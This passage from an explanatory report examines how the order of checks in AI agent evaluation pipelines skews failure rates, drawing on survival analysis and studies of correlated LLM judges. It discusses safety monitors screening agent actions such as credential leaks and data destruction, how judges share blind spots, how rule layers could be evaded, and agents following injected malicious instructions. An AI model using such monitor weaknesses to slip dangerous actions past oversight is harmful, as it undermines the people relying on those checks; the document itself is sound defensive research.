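The amount of overlap can also vary between models. In Beesetty's study, it ranged from 10.9% of failures for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72.3% for Neural-Chat-7b, and it tended to be higher for less accurate models. In a table comparing these two models, the failure labels for Claude Sonnet 5 would barely depend on the order of checks, while those for Neural-Chat-7b would depend largely on it.

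The same thing can happen with one model under different conditions. In Prejzner's tests of a 7-billion-parameter model, the main label changed from malformed messages at 8-bit precision to arithmetic at 4-bit and fixation at 3-bit, which looks like an orderly decline. The 3-bit label is fairly secure because 13 of the 20 failures matched only one rule, but the 6-bit label is less so because none of the 21 failures did.

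### When a fixed order makes sense

One good reason to fix the order is to rank failures by severity. For decades, US police forces that sent summary crime counts to the FBI followed a Hierarchy Rule, which ranked seven offences from murder down to motor vehicle theft and counted only the most serious one in each incident. If someone robbed and then murdered a victim, the statistics included only the murder.

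The FBI later collected fuller records, which revealed what the rule had left out. According to the FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics, 2019* (2023), applying the rule to the 2019 records left the count of 6,590 murders unchanged but reduced vehicle thefts from 318,516 to 304,800. The range rule predicts this because the top offence keeps its full count, while the bottom one keeps only the incidents with no other ranked offence. Removing the rule raised the vehicle theft count by 4.5%, the same as the average difference that Rantala, a statistician at the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, had found between the two systems in records from 1991 to 1996.

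The effect was small because 88.4% of the 2019 incidents involved a single offence. Even so, the FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics* (2015) reports that many police forces hesitated to adopt the fuller system because they feared it would make crime appear to have risen. To prevent this, the FBI applied the old rule to the new records when it calculated trends. A developer that reorders its checks has a similar problem, and can recalculate the old profile only if it has kept the verdicts.

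A severity ranking works if the checks run in order of severity and readers understand that each lower count covers items whose worst fault is of that kind. The airline's order is not a severity ranking, because it puts the cheap checks first and the harm check last. In the order C, B, A, the log would show 130 harmful proposals, 110 that broke policy without being harmful, and 60 whose only fault was in format or permissions. A safety manager could use that profile as it stands. But the airline would have to pay for the judge model to read all 1,000 proposals, instead of the 740 it reads in the cheaper order.

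An evaluation can rank faults by severity and still keep information about the less severe ones. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) scores a medical chatbot's answer by its most severe fault and separately counts how many categories of fault the answer contains.

The other main defence is that the earliest fault is the one to repair. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a system meant to improve AI agents automatically, orders its labels to assign a failure with several symptoms to its earliest cause instead of its most visible one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that if a plan sends a coding agent to the wrong module, everything the agent does afterwards follows from that mistake, so counting each later error separately would exaggerate how much is wrong. The guide admits that evidence for its procedure is limited.

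Sometimes a later question makes no sense until an earlier one has been answered. In *CTBench* (2026), a test of agents that diagnose faults in telephone networks, experts first check whether the agent has produced a readable answer, because they can't judge whether it identified the right device if it didn't name one.

Prejzner found a case where the argument holds up well. At 8-bit precision, the 7-billion-parameter model often wrote a tool's name in the wrong field. The parser rejected the message, so the tool never ran, and the failure received one tag for a malformed message and another for a missing call. The only defect was the malformed message, and the order of the rules happened to assign the failure to that category. Evidence from outside the classifier supports this assignment. In one group of six tasks that the model had failed this way, a repair step that rewrote the malformed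 messages turned five into passes.

The airline's checks have no such link. A refund that the fare doesn't allow still violates policy after someone corrects its format. The airline runs A first because it takes few resources to run, so the order is not evidence that failures of A cause failures of B.

Even when the labels follow the order of events, the earliest mistake may not have caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replayed 596 failed runs and tested at each step whether the correct remaining actions could still rescue the task. Only 66 runs had a step where a rescue stopped being possible. Such runs made up 36.4% of failures on airline tasks and 2.3% on retail tasks. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared labels for the first mistake with estimates of the agent's chance of success after each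 step. Depending on who supplied the labels, 65% to 87% of the labels fell after the damage had been done or at a step where the chance of success did not drop.

Some developers keep a fixed order but record more than one label. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), reviewers gave each of 263 failures a primary label for the earliest mistake that explained the outcome, and added secondary labels for validation and repair problems that had their own evidence. *AgentTriage* (2026), which diagnoses security failures, fixes its order in advance and reports the first two weak layers that the evidence supports. If the airline logged the first two failures for each proposal, it would miss 20 of the 470 failures that a full set of checks would find, instead of the 170 it misses now.

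## Later failures that are hidden and later failures that never happen

The masked verdicts in the airline example are easy to accept as real, because an engineer can still run the later checks on the stored proposals. Other missing verdicts are harder to make sense of. If the airline changed check A to correct badly formatted proposals and send them on, check B would receive something the agent didn't write, and its verdict might differ from the one it would have reached on the original. Or suppose an agent handling a complaint opens the wrong customer's record at its second step and gives up at its third. With the right record, it might have offered a forbidden refund at its tenth step, but nobody can look this up because the run has no tenth step.

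A later failure can be missing from a log because nobody ran the check, because an earlier check changed the item, or because the later step never took place. The underlying rate is a simple count in the first case, needs a more careful definition in the second, and may not exist in the third.

### The objection from medicine

Prentice, Kalbfleisch and colleagues (1978), in *The Analysis of Failure Times in the Presence of Competing Risks*, criticised giving each patient a latent failure time for every cause. They discussed bone marrow transplants for leukaemia, after which a patient may die of a complication or the leukaemia may return. If a patient dies of an infection after four months, the latent-time approach also gives this patient a date on which the leukaemia would have returned, perhaps after eleven months.

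Prentice and colleagues objected that such a date has no physical interpretation. No examination of the patient could have found it. The date would also depend on how the doctors had prevented the infection. For example, they might have lowered the dose of the drugs that suppress the immune system, but that dose can also affect whether leukaemia returns. Prentice and colleagues concluded that the question of what the failure rate would be with one cause removed is not well posed until someone specifies how the cause is removed.

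They proposed working instead with cause-specific hazards, the medical equivalent of conditional rates, which researchers can estimate from what they observe without assuming anything about events that didn't happen. If the objection applied in full to safety checks, developers should report check B's conditional rate of 9.8% and not try to estimate its underlying rate of 16.0%.

### Checks that only read

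The objection is much weaker when a check reads a finished item and changes nothing. A stored proposal can be tested for a refund policy violation just as a stored blood sample can be tested for an antibody, and understanding the result doesn't require imagining a world without check A. The 80 proposals that fail both A and B exist and violate the policy, so the 16.0% comes from an ordinary count that the pipeline didn't finish.

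Some evaluation tools keep the records needed to run further checks after an agent has stopped. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which ten modules score an agent's recorded run after it ends. The modules work independently, so a low score for planning does not prevent the security module from examining the same run, and developers can add a module later without affecting the others. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes keeping each run's tool calls, logs and final state, so that its safety can be assessed later without running the agent again.

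An experiment on long tasks shows how much a second look at a log can change its interpretation. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-8B, a bookkeeping task with 400 easy steps. At each step the model received a record and had to reply with a running count of the records, the record's code in capitals, the sum of two numbers and a copied token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

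Serval's original scoring program gave each reply at most one error label. It tested the count before the code and the sum, so a reply with a wrong count and a wrong sum was labeled only as a counting error. When Serval inserted a list of previously seen codes before each step, the model on one of the two machines got the count wrong in 6,732 of 8,000 replies. The single labels hid 38 of the 43 replies with an error in the code or the sum, so the list seemed to cut the rate of such errors from 0.43% to 0.076% per step (p = 0.0002).

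After an external review pointed out the problem, Serval scored every part of every logged reply separately. The rates became 0.45% without the list and 0.52% with it, and the apparent improvement disappeared (p = 0.71). Serval didn't need to run the model again because the logged replies already contained the wrong sums.

An engineer can recover a later verdict this way only if the log holds everything the check reads. Reddy and colleagues' gates read the airline's database as well as the proposed call. To run one of them a week later, the engineer needs the database as it stood when the agent made the call, because the customer may have changed the booking since.

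### Checks that repair

*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) examines what happens when a gate can alter the action it judges. It combines three gates, which check whether an agent has the authority to act, whether the budget can cover the action and whether the data behind the action are valid. Each gate can allow the action, modify it, refer it to a person or block it, and the system adopts the most restrictive of the three responses.

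If no gate rewrites anything, the gates' combined response is the same whatever order they run in, and adding another gate never makes the system more permissive. Besanson proved this and confirmed it with an exhaustive computer check of the possible responses. In the airline's pipeline, for example, the same 700 proposals go ahead in all six orders.

Besanson's evidence gate rewrites actions by replacing invalid figures with approved ones. If an agent that orders stock has used the wrong unit price, the replacement changes the value of the order that the authority and budget gates have to check. If all three gates check the original order at the same time, the authority gate may approve a small order, and the system may then correct the price and place an order above the agent's limit. The gate may also hold back an order that would have been acceptable at the correct price.

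A second kind of repair makes the order of the gates matter too. Besanson's budget gate can reduce an order to the largest quantity the budget allows. In this invented example, an agent wants 100 units, the correct price is 10 per unit and the budget is 600:

| Order of repairs | Agent used a price of 5 | Agent used a price of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct the price, then fit the budget | 60 units for 600 | 60 units for 600 |
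| Fit the budget, then correct the price | 100 units for 1,000 | 30 units for 300 |

With a price of 5, the budget gate passes an order costing 500 unchanged, and the correction then raises the cost to 1,000. With a price of 20, the gate cuts the order to 30 units, although the budget would have covered 60.

Besanson tried both orders on a grid of 243 combinations of quantity, prices and budgets. The results differed in 86 of them (35%), and in 150 of 200 combinations outside the grid (75%). Both percentages depend on the values Besanson chose to test. The study involved no AI model, and Besanson presents it as a demonstration of the mechanism rather than an estimate of how common the problem is in practice.

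Besanson fixes the sequence of repairs, with the evidence gate first, and then runs every gate again on the repaired action. The second pass would catch the order for 1,000 in the example, but not the order for 30 units, which is needlessly small but satisfies every gate. The fixed sequence therefore matters too. Besanson adds that it may not be enough with three or more repairing gates, because one repair can make an earlier one necessary again.

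The objection of Prentice and colleagues still partly applies here. An analyst can establish whether the original order would fail the budget check and whether the corrected order would. But these are different facts, so the budget check has no single underlying rate until the analyst specifies which version of the order it applies to. The log should therefore record which version each gate checked. If a language model makes the repair, for example by revising a plan that a gate has rejected, it may produce a different version each time. The later check's probability of failure is then defined over the possible revisions.

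Checks can also affect each other even when neither alters the items being checked. Besanson's budget gate deducts the cost of each action the agent carries out. If the authority gate blocks an expensive order, more money remains for the next one, which may then pass the budget gate. Anyone recovering a missing budget verdict has to choose between the budget as it stood at the time and the budget as it would have stood under different checks.

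### Runs that go wrong early

The steps of an agent's run depend on one another much more closely than proposals in a queue do. Serval tested this dependence in the bookkeeping task, where the model's own replies, including any mistakes, stay in its context. At around step 100, Serval edited the model's latest reply to make its count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still 10 too high about 20 steps later.

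Such a run still has a step 120, but that step follows a wrong count. To find out what would have happened after a correct count, an experimenter has to remove the error. In another experiment, Serval inserted irrelevant text before every step, and the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs within 200 steps. When Serval also stated the correct count before each new record, the model never lost count. When Serval stated it only once, just after the first mistake, 8 of the 15 runs returned to the correct count for at least five steps, and 4 of those 8 went wrong again later. The later steps of a run "without the counting error" therefore depend on how the experimenter removes the error, as Prentice and colleagues argued about patients.

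The same difficulty is greater when a run ends early. One of the four behaviour categories in *AgentAudit* is "safe by incompetence", for an agent that avoids carrying out a malicious instruction only because it failed to understand the task. Nag and colleagues warn against reading this as robust security. Such a run adds nothing to a count of harmful actions. If the agent had understood the task, it might have obeyed the malicious instruction, or it might have recognised the attack and refused. An engineer cannot determine which from the recorded trace, however many checks they run on it.

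New runs can show what happens under a particular change. Zhu and colleagues moved seven existing benchmarks to a common system for running agents. On one set of database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. Judging from the traces, this was mostly because the original system required commands in a text format and often couldn't read the model's attempts, whereas the new one used structured tool calls. No one could have predicted the size of the gain from the old logs, because an unreadable command had prevented the steps that should have followed it. The effect of removing format errors also depends on what else changes with them. The new system changed prompts and other arrangements too, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell by 11 to 36 points on three groups of customer-service tasks.

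Without new runs, a developer can still estimate a hazard, which was Serval's main measure. For duplicate recognition, a run counted as at risk until its first duplicate error. The hazard was about six times as high after step 200 as before.

This left open whether the model was getting worse at recognising duplicates or was reacting to its own earlier mistakes. A run that had made no duplicate error could still have a wrong sum in its history, and earlier research had found that errors in a model's context lead to more errors. Serval therefore repeated the analysis, censoring each run at its first error of any kind so that every remaining step had an error-free history.

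| When the run stops counting | Machine | Duplicate errors before step 200 | Duplicate errors after step 200 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First duplicate error | First | 7 in 3,713 steps (0.19%) | 12 in 1,063 steps (1.1%) |
| First error of any kind | First | 3 in 2,682 steps (0.11%) | 5 in 385 steps (1.3%) |
| First error of any kind | Second | 2 in 2,612 steps (0.08%) | 5 in 414 steps (1.2%) |

The hazard still rose, which suggests that earlier mistakes do not explain the whole increase. But Serval calls this complementary evidence rather than a test, because the decision to censor at any error was made after the data had been seen, and only five late errors remained on each machine. The stricter rule had removed almost two thirds of the late steps on the first machine.

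The runs continued after every error, so the censoring happened only in the analysis. Even so, the 385 late steps come from runs that had made no errors for 200 steps. Applying their 1.3% to the other runs, as if those had also stayed free of errors, would repeat the mistake of applying check B's 9.8% to proposals that had failed check A.

The later steps were also harder, because repeats of a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier could only appear late in the task. On the first machine, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier, which appeared throughout, before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards. The increase in errors came from the long-distance repeats and from false alarms, which rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740. A hazard that rises with the step number can therefore reflect what the later steps contain as well as a decline in the model.

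### How evaluations record more than one failure

Recent evaluations use at least five conventions for handling items that fail, or could fail, in more than one way. Each convention suits some kinds of missing failure better than others.

| What the evaluation records | Where it works best | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The earliest mistake only | Runs in which the later trouble follows from that mistake | Unrelated later faults |
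| The earliest mistake and selected secondary labels | Runs that continue after a mistake, or after a repair | Faults outside the secondary list |
| Every fault with supporting evidence | Finished items that checks only read | Which faults caused the others |
| Nothing, because the item leaves the sample | Later questions that have no meaning after the early failure | How the missing items would have done |
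| A failure on every later requirement | Products that are useless unless an early requirement holds | What the product got right |

Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) follow the first convention in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*. They collected 50 failed agent runs in which human annotators had labelled only the first consequential error. The labels in three of the four older datasets they used also mark a single earliest or decisive error. If an agent misreads a file and later makes a bad edit for an unrelated reason, such labels omit the second fault, and the developer will discover it only after fixing the misreading.

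The mistake that a judge labels as the earliest may also be only the first one it found. The runs had a median length of 286,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and Raj and colleagues argue that AI judges tend to settle on a plausible explanation before they have read enough. They tested this by asking judges to keep searching for evidence they had not examined. Over three further rounds, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.471 to 0.608 on an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, while asking it only to reconsider raised the score to 0.479. For GPT-5.5, both instructions raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569.

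*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* adds secondary labels to the earliest mistake, with 397 of them across its 263 failed runs. In 198 runs, the agent never tested the feature the way a user would encounter it. In 140 it carried a known problem forward, and in 59 it kept patching software that was already broken. This convention suits the benchmark because runs continue after a failure. An agent that has not met a requirement after two corrections still receives the next request, so the later stages take place, although sometimes on broken code.

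The secondary labels cover only problems with testing and repair, so there is no label for a second programming fault. The two most common primary causes were incorrect behaviour (70 runs) and software that wouldn't build or run (69). Of the 69 broken programs, 65 met none of the final requirements, whereas 58 of the 70 with incorrect behaviour met some. A program that doesn't start may also contain plenty of incorrect behaviour, so the two totals are a poor guide to how often agents make each kind of mistake.

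Other evaluations record every fault they find. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes for multi-agent systems, and one run can show many of them. *AgentAudit* reports a primary cause and any secondary causes. Recording every fault is the most informative convention for finished items, and it allowed Beesetty to compare different orders of the same labels.

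In an agent's run, however, several labels can describe a single mistake. An agent that misunderstands its instructions will probably also choose the wrong tool and give it the wrong input, so three low scores may need only one repair. Nag and colleagues account for this dependence in their overall score by giving the most weight to preserving the user's instruction and receiving correct output from tools, because a failure of either undermines every later stage. Even a long list of labels leaves out faults in steps that the agent never reached.

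Leaving an item out of the scores avoids inventing a verdict for it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something that fits a concept, such as an example, and then to judge whether their own output fits. They leave an item out if the model fails a prerequisite. This is reasonable when a model refuses to write the reasoning it was asked for, because it then has nothing to judge. But they also leave out items if the model answered the original multiple-choice question incorrectly, even though it could still write an example and give a verdict on it.

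The resulting scores are conditional rates, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say readers should treat them that way. They warn that the exclusions may remove harder questions, and different ones for different models. A weaker model could end up with an easier test. They keep the excluded items in their logs so other researchers can examine them.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OCTAVE*, do the opposite and count everything after an early failure as failed. They asked each of 11 AI systems to build 180 browser games, giving 1,980 records. A judge model first decides from the source code whether a game can run, and then whether it meets six public and four hidden requirements. A game that is missing or cannot run scores zero on all ten, as happened with 394 records (19.9%).

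Across all records, the systems met 3,947 of 11,880 public requirements, or 33.2%. All of these successes came from the 1,586 records that passed the first stage, which had 9,516 requirements, so the rate among those records was 41.5%. Someone who wants to play the games should prefer the 33.2%, because a game that won't start does none of the things it should. But if the question is how well the systems write particular features, there is a reason to prefer a rate without the automatic zeros. The judge only reads code, so it can assess whether a broken game contains working logic for, say, enemy movement, but the scoring replaces that available verdict with a zero.

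But the 41.5% is also an imperfect measure of feature-writing. For 105 of the 180 tasks, Li and colleagues count a game as unable to run only if it met none of the public requirements and the judge mentioned that it couldn't run. Excluding those games removes only zeros, which raises the average. The exclusions also leave each system with a different set of tasks. On the 103 tasks where all 11 systems passed the first stage, the rate was 43.2%.

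The choice of convention can also change a ranking. Across all records, GPT-5.5 ranked seventh of the 11 systems on public requirements, with 26.9%. When only games that passed the first stage are counted, its rate rises to about 32% but its rank falls to tenth. Three systems overtake it because they failed the first stage in 21% to 27% of their games, compared with 16% for GPT-5.5, so excluding those failures removes more automatic zeros from their rates.

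## Why the same check looks weaker when it runs later

Check B would stop 16.0% of the airline's proposals if it saw all of them, but when it runs after check A, it stops only 9.8% of those it receives. B applies the same policy in both positions, but its input differs because A has already removed some of the proposals that B would have stopped.

### When a later position lowers the rate

For any check, let u be its underlying rate, e the share of all items that earlier checks stop, and q the share that would fail this check but that an earlier one stops first. The check receives a share 1 − e of the items and stops a share u − q, so its conditional rate is

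h = (u − q) / (1 − e)

Subtracting this from the underlying rate gives

u − h = (q − u × e) / (1 − e)

If failing this check were independent of failing an earlier one, the overlap q would equal u × e, and the conditional and underlying rates would be equal. The conditional rate is lower than the underlying rate when q is greater than u × e, and higher when q is less. Only this comparison determines the direction of the difference, because 1 − e is positive whenever any items reach the check.

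For B, independence would mean an overlap of 16% of A's 180 rejects, or 28.8 proposals. The actual overlap is 80. Dividing the surplus of 51.2 by the 820 proposals that reach B gives 6.2 percentage points, which is the gap between 16.0% and 9.8%. (A first-failure log doesn't record the overlap.)

The conditional rate is higher than the rate among all replies when the failures tend to exclude each other. Suppose the airline's first check stops replies that wrongly refuse a refund, and its second stops replies that grant a refund the fare doesn't allow, so no reply can fail both. If 200 of 1,000 replies wrongly refuse and 80 wrongly grant, the second check stops 80 of the 800 replies it receives. Its conditional rate is 10.0%, although only 8.0% of all replies make that mistake. If wrongful refusals rose to 400 and wrongful refunds stayed at 80, the conditional rate would rise to 13.3% (80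 of 600), and the agent would seem to be granting wrongful refunds more often.

### Who survives the early checks

Positive dependence is probably more common than exclusion, partly because only some items have anything wrong with them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, and each of two checks catches 80% of harmful proposals and never stops a harmless one. The checks' errors on harmful proposals are independent. Whichever check runs first stops 160 proposals (16.0%). The second receives the remaining 840, of which 40 are harmful, and stops 32 (3.8%). Its stop rate is lower because it receives fewer harmful proposals, though it still catches 80% of them.

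A fair test of the second check would therefore count only harmful proposals. Even then, its detection rate may fall, because the 40 that got past the first check may be harder to recognise than the original 200.

Survival analysts call unmeasured differences of this kind frailty. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, imagine a trial in which an undiscovered gene gives half the patients a hazard of 0.5 and the others 0.1. In the untreated group, the average hazard starts at 0.3 and falls towards 0.1 because the high-risk patients die sooner, although no patient's own hazard changes. By time 5, high-risk patients make up only 21 of the 173 survivors.

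The treatment in this example halves every patient's hazard. It also keeps more of the high-risk patients alive, so at time 5 they are 72 of the 267 survivors in the treated group. The ratio of the two groups' hazards at that point is about 0.70, which makes the treatment look weaker than it is. Similarly, a new version of the airline's agent that halved the chance of every kind of failure could seem to improve less at a late check, because more of its difficult proposals would reach that check. Bartlett and colleagues chose a common event and a large difference in risk to make the effect visible. The effect is smaller when events are rare.

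If the hidden chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, the decline has a simple formula. Van Eekelen, Putter and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction*, use it for couples trying to conceive. If the average chance in the first cycle is μ, the average among couples still trying after s unsuccessful cycles is

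μ / (1 + sθ)

where θ measures how much the couples differ. With θ at 0.15, the value in their simulations, the average halves in about seven cycles. Each couple's own chance stays the same throughout, but the more fertile couples leave the group first.

### Five identical checks

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) applies the same mathematics to a sequence of checks on a model's answers. An answer goes out only if every check accepts it. Each bad answer has its own chance of slipping past a check, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. For a given bad answer, that chance is the same at every check, and the checks decide independently. This describes one verifier run repeatedly, or several verifiers with the same blind spots.

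Two quantities fix the parameters. The average chance of slipping past is a / (a + b), and the correlation between two verdicts on the same bad answer is 1 / (a + b + 1). Han's main example sets both to 0.3, which gives a = 0.7 and b ≈ 1.63. After j checks, the survivors' chances again follow a Beta distribution, with a + j in place of a, so their average chance of slipping past the next check is

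(a + j) / (a + b + j)

This is 0.30 for the first check, 1.7/3.33 = 0.51 for the second and 2.7/4.33 = 0.62 for the third. For 1,000 bad answers, the formula gives:

| Check | Bad answers received | Share caught | Bad answers left | Left if checks were independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 1,000 | 70% | 300 | 300 |
| Second | 300 | 49% | 153 | 90 |
| Third | 153 | 38% | 95 | 27 |
| Fourth | 95 | 31% | 66 | 8 |
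| Fifth | 66 | 26% | 49 | 2 |

The five checks are identical, but someone comparing their catch rates would conclude that the fifth is only about a third as good as the first. The formula for couples gives the same rates, with μ = 0.7 and θ = 1/(a + b) = 0.43.

Han assumes that half the original answers are wrong and that the checks never reject a correct one. After five checks, 4.7% of the answers that get through are wrong. An operator who measured the first check and assumed the checks were independent would expect 0.24%, so the failure rate is about 20 times what the operator would expect. After ten checks, it is about 3,000 times the expected rate.

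Independent checks each remove the same proportion of the remaining bad answers. But in Han's model, the number left eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b), where k is the number of checks, so doubling the number of checks leaves about a third as many. This kind of verifier may also never catch some bad answers. If half of all answers are bad and the verifier never catches 10% of those, at most 91% of the accepted answers can be correct, however many checks the operator adds.

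Han tested the method only on synthetic data. In one test, Han fitted the model to eight verdicts on each of 4,000 simulated bad answers. The fitted model predicted that 95.4% of answers accepted by five checks would be correct, and the true figure was 95.3%. Because the data came from the same model that Han was fitting, the test shows that the estimation works but not how closely real verifiers follow a Beta distribution.

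Real verifiers do at least share mistakes on the scale that Han's example assumes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six judges. The judges accepted wrong answers 51% of the time on average, so if their errors had been independent, six or more would have accepted the same answer in at most about 15% of cases.

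Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of the reference answers for those 51 items may be debatable, since each was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed.

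The amount of dependence also varies with the task. On graduate-level science questions, Iyengar found that taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the system's accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on how many candidate answers the judges had to choose from. On the mathematics problems, the extra calls made almost no difference. When Iyengar predicted the gain on the science questions from the judges' average accuracy, the prediction was too high by at least a factor of two, because the average did not reflect how the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question.

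### One rule layer and four judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about safety checks. It examines whether layers that screen an agent's actions miss the same actions. Of the 1,119 labeled actions, 560 are ones a safeguard should block, such as commands that leak credentials or destroy data. The first layer is a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The others are four language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

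Every layer checked every action, so no layer's result hid another's. Yang could therefore directly count how many of the 560 dangerous actions got past any two layers.

The rules missed 75 actions (13.4%), and Opus missed 59 (10.5%). If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions, and they missed 7 of the same actions (1.3%). Haiku also missed 59. If its misses were independent of Opus's, both models would miss 1.1%, but they missed 29 of the same actions (5.2%).

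These counts show how Opus would have looked as the second check in a sequence. On its own it catches 501 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 89.5%. After the rules, it receives the 75 they missed and catches 68, or 91%. After Haiku, it receives 59 and catches 30, or 51%. The same calculation from Yang's counts for all three Claude judges gives:

| Judge | Alone | After the rules | After Haiku | After Opus | After Sonnet |
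|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku | 89.5% | 88.0% | – | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| Opus | 89.5% | 90.7% | 50.8% | – | 48.4% |
| Sonnet | 83.0% | 86.7% | 27.1% | 16.9% | – |

Each judge's catch rate changes by less than four percentage points when the judge runs after the rules, but falls by at least a third when it runs after another judge. Sonnet's falls by up to four fifths. A developer who saw Sonnet catch 17% of the dangerous actions that reached it might remove it as a poor judge, although it catches 83% when it runs alone.

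Sonnet does slightly better after the rules than alone, which is a faint sign of exclusion. Both layers missed the same 10 actions, compared with 12.7 expected if their misses were independent, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

Yang also calculates that two judges are equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules with one judge to about 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' about as much as the Claude models' did with one another.

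The evidence that the rules are independent is weaker than the evidence that the judges are not. The data failed the formal test of independence that Yang had planned. Yang detected no link, but seven joint misses are too few to rule out a moderate one in either direction. When Yang ran the rules and the Claude judges on another team's collection of risky commands, every layer missed most of them, and the pairs that included the rules were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. Nobody in the study was trying to defeat the layers, and an attacker who knew the rules could write actions that matched none of them.

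The provider also ran 50 of the 112 batches for one judge, Opus, on an older version than Yang had requested. Yang then repeated the collection with the version fixed for each of the three Claude models. The miss rates changed considerably, but the contrast between the two kinds of pair did not.

### Whether an escalation counts as a catch

The judges could also return "review", which sends the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than any other layer. It missed 8 dangerous actions if a review counts as a catch, or 55 if a review counts as a miss because nothing has stopped the action.

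Yang reports that the choice of whether to count escalations as catches reversed five conclusions, and that counting them favored GPT-5.5 each time. When they were not counted, GPT-5.5 went from clearly the most accurate judge to an ordinary one, and from the judge least correlated with the others to one much like them. As a fourth judge, it added 13 catches to the other three instead of 21. The apparent benefit of pairing judges from different companies halved. Pairs that included the rules significantly beat pairs of judges in all 12 comparisons instead of 6. The last two seem to be changes of degree more than reversals.

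Whether escalations count as catches matters even more for a check that runs second. GPT-5.5 caught 53 of the 59 actions that Haiku missed (90%) if they do, but 45 of 76 (59%) if they don't. The choice matters little for the pair in the main comparison. With escalations counted as misses, Opus caught 91% of what the rules missed and 54% of what Haiku missed. Which count is right depends on whether someone is available to review the escalated actions, and the study had no data on that.

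### Solo accuracy and added protection

A check's catch rate depends heavily on what runs before it, so its accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it contributes. Yang measured a new layer's contribution by its sole-failure count, which is the number of dangerous actions that the layer caught and three other judges all missed. Yang summed this count over the four possible trios of judges, so one action can count more than once. The figures here treat escalations as misses.

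The rules missed 13.9% of dangerous actions on their own, and the judges missed 13.3% on average. Despite these similar miss rates, adding the rules to three judges caught 86 more actions, whereas adding the fourth judge caught 22 more. Adding a crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, still caught 9 more.

Yang then extended the rules with a pack written for cloud computing, which cut their miss rate to 11.1%. The pack added no protection when combined with any three judges, because each action it newly caught was already caught by at least one judge in every trio. If the rules ran first, a first-failure log would show 16 more catches for the rules and 16 fewer for the judges, even though the system would stop the same actions.

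The better rules also made some of the judges look worse. On the collection with most of the cloud-related actions, and counting escalations as catches, Sonnet caught 43 of the 46 dangerous actions that the original rules missed, or 93%. With the pack installed, the rules missed only 29, and Sonnet caught 26 of them, or 90%. The numbers are small, but Sonnet's verdicts did not change. Its catch rate fell because the pack's rules stopped 17 actions that Sonnet had caught before.

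This was only one pack of rules, and rules aimed at actions the judges miss might have added something. The rules' competence matters as well as their independence. The original rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in the same collection, so more than half still reached a judge running after them.

### Hard cases and shared blind spots

Judges could miss the same actions because those actions are hard for any checker to catch, or because the judges work in similar ways and share weaknesses. Either would make a later judge look weaker. A different kind of check would help if the judges share weaknesses, but might not if the actions are hard for any checker to catch.

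To separate the two explanations, Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many layers missed it, not counting the pair of judges being examined. When the score came from only the other two judges, it accounted for 53.9% of the pair's excess joint misses, or 61.8% with escalations counted as misses. When the score also included the rules, the figures fell to 31.8% and 48.1%. Because the results depend so heavily on how difficulty is measured, Yang concluded that the data can't separate the two explanations.

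A shared weakness to disguised commands, such as encoded ones, seems unlikely to be responsible. Yang suspected that these commands might fool several judges at once, but pairs of judges were less likely to miss disguised actions together. This finding rests on very few cases.

Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it, and found that difficulty explained little. If the nine judges had erred independently among items of similar difficulty, their majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72%. Differences in difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of that shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer measure. This doesn't contradict Yang, because items that people find clear may still be hard for every model.

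Software engineers have known about shared difficulty for decades. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, recounts research showing that separately written versions of a program tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Rovai's own case is an example of a shared mechanism. A pipeline for comparing two satellite catalogues calculated seven figures both directly in Python and by querying a database, and stopped if the results disagreed. The two methods agreed on all seven figures, but three were wrong.

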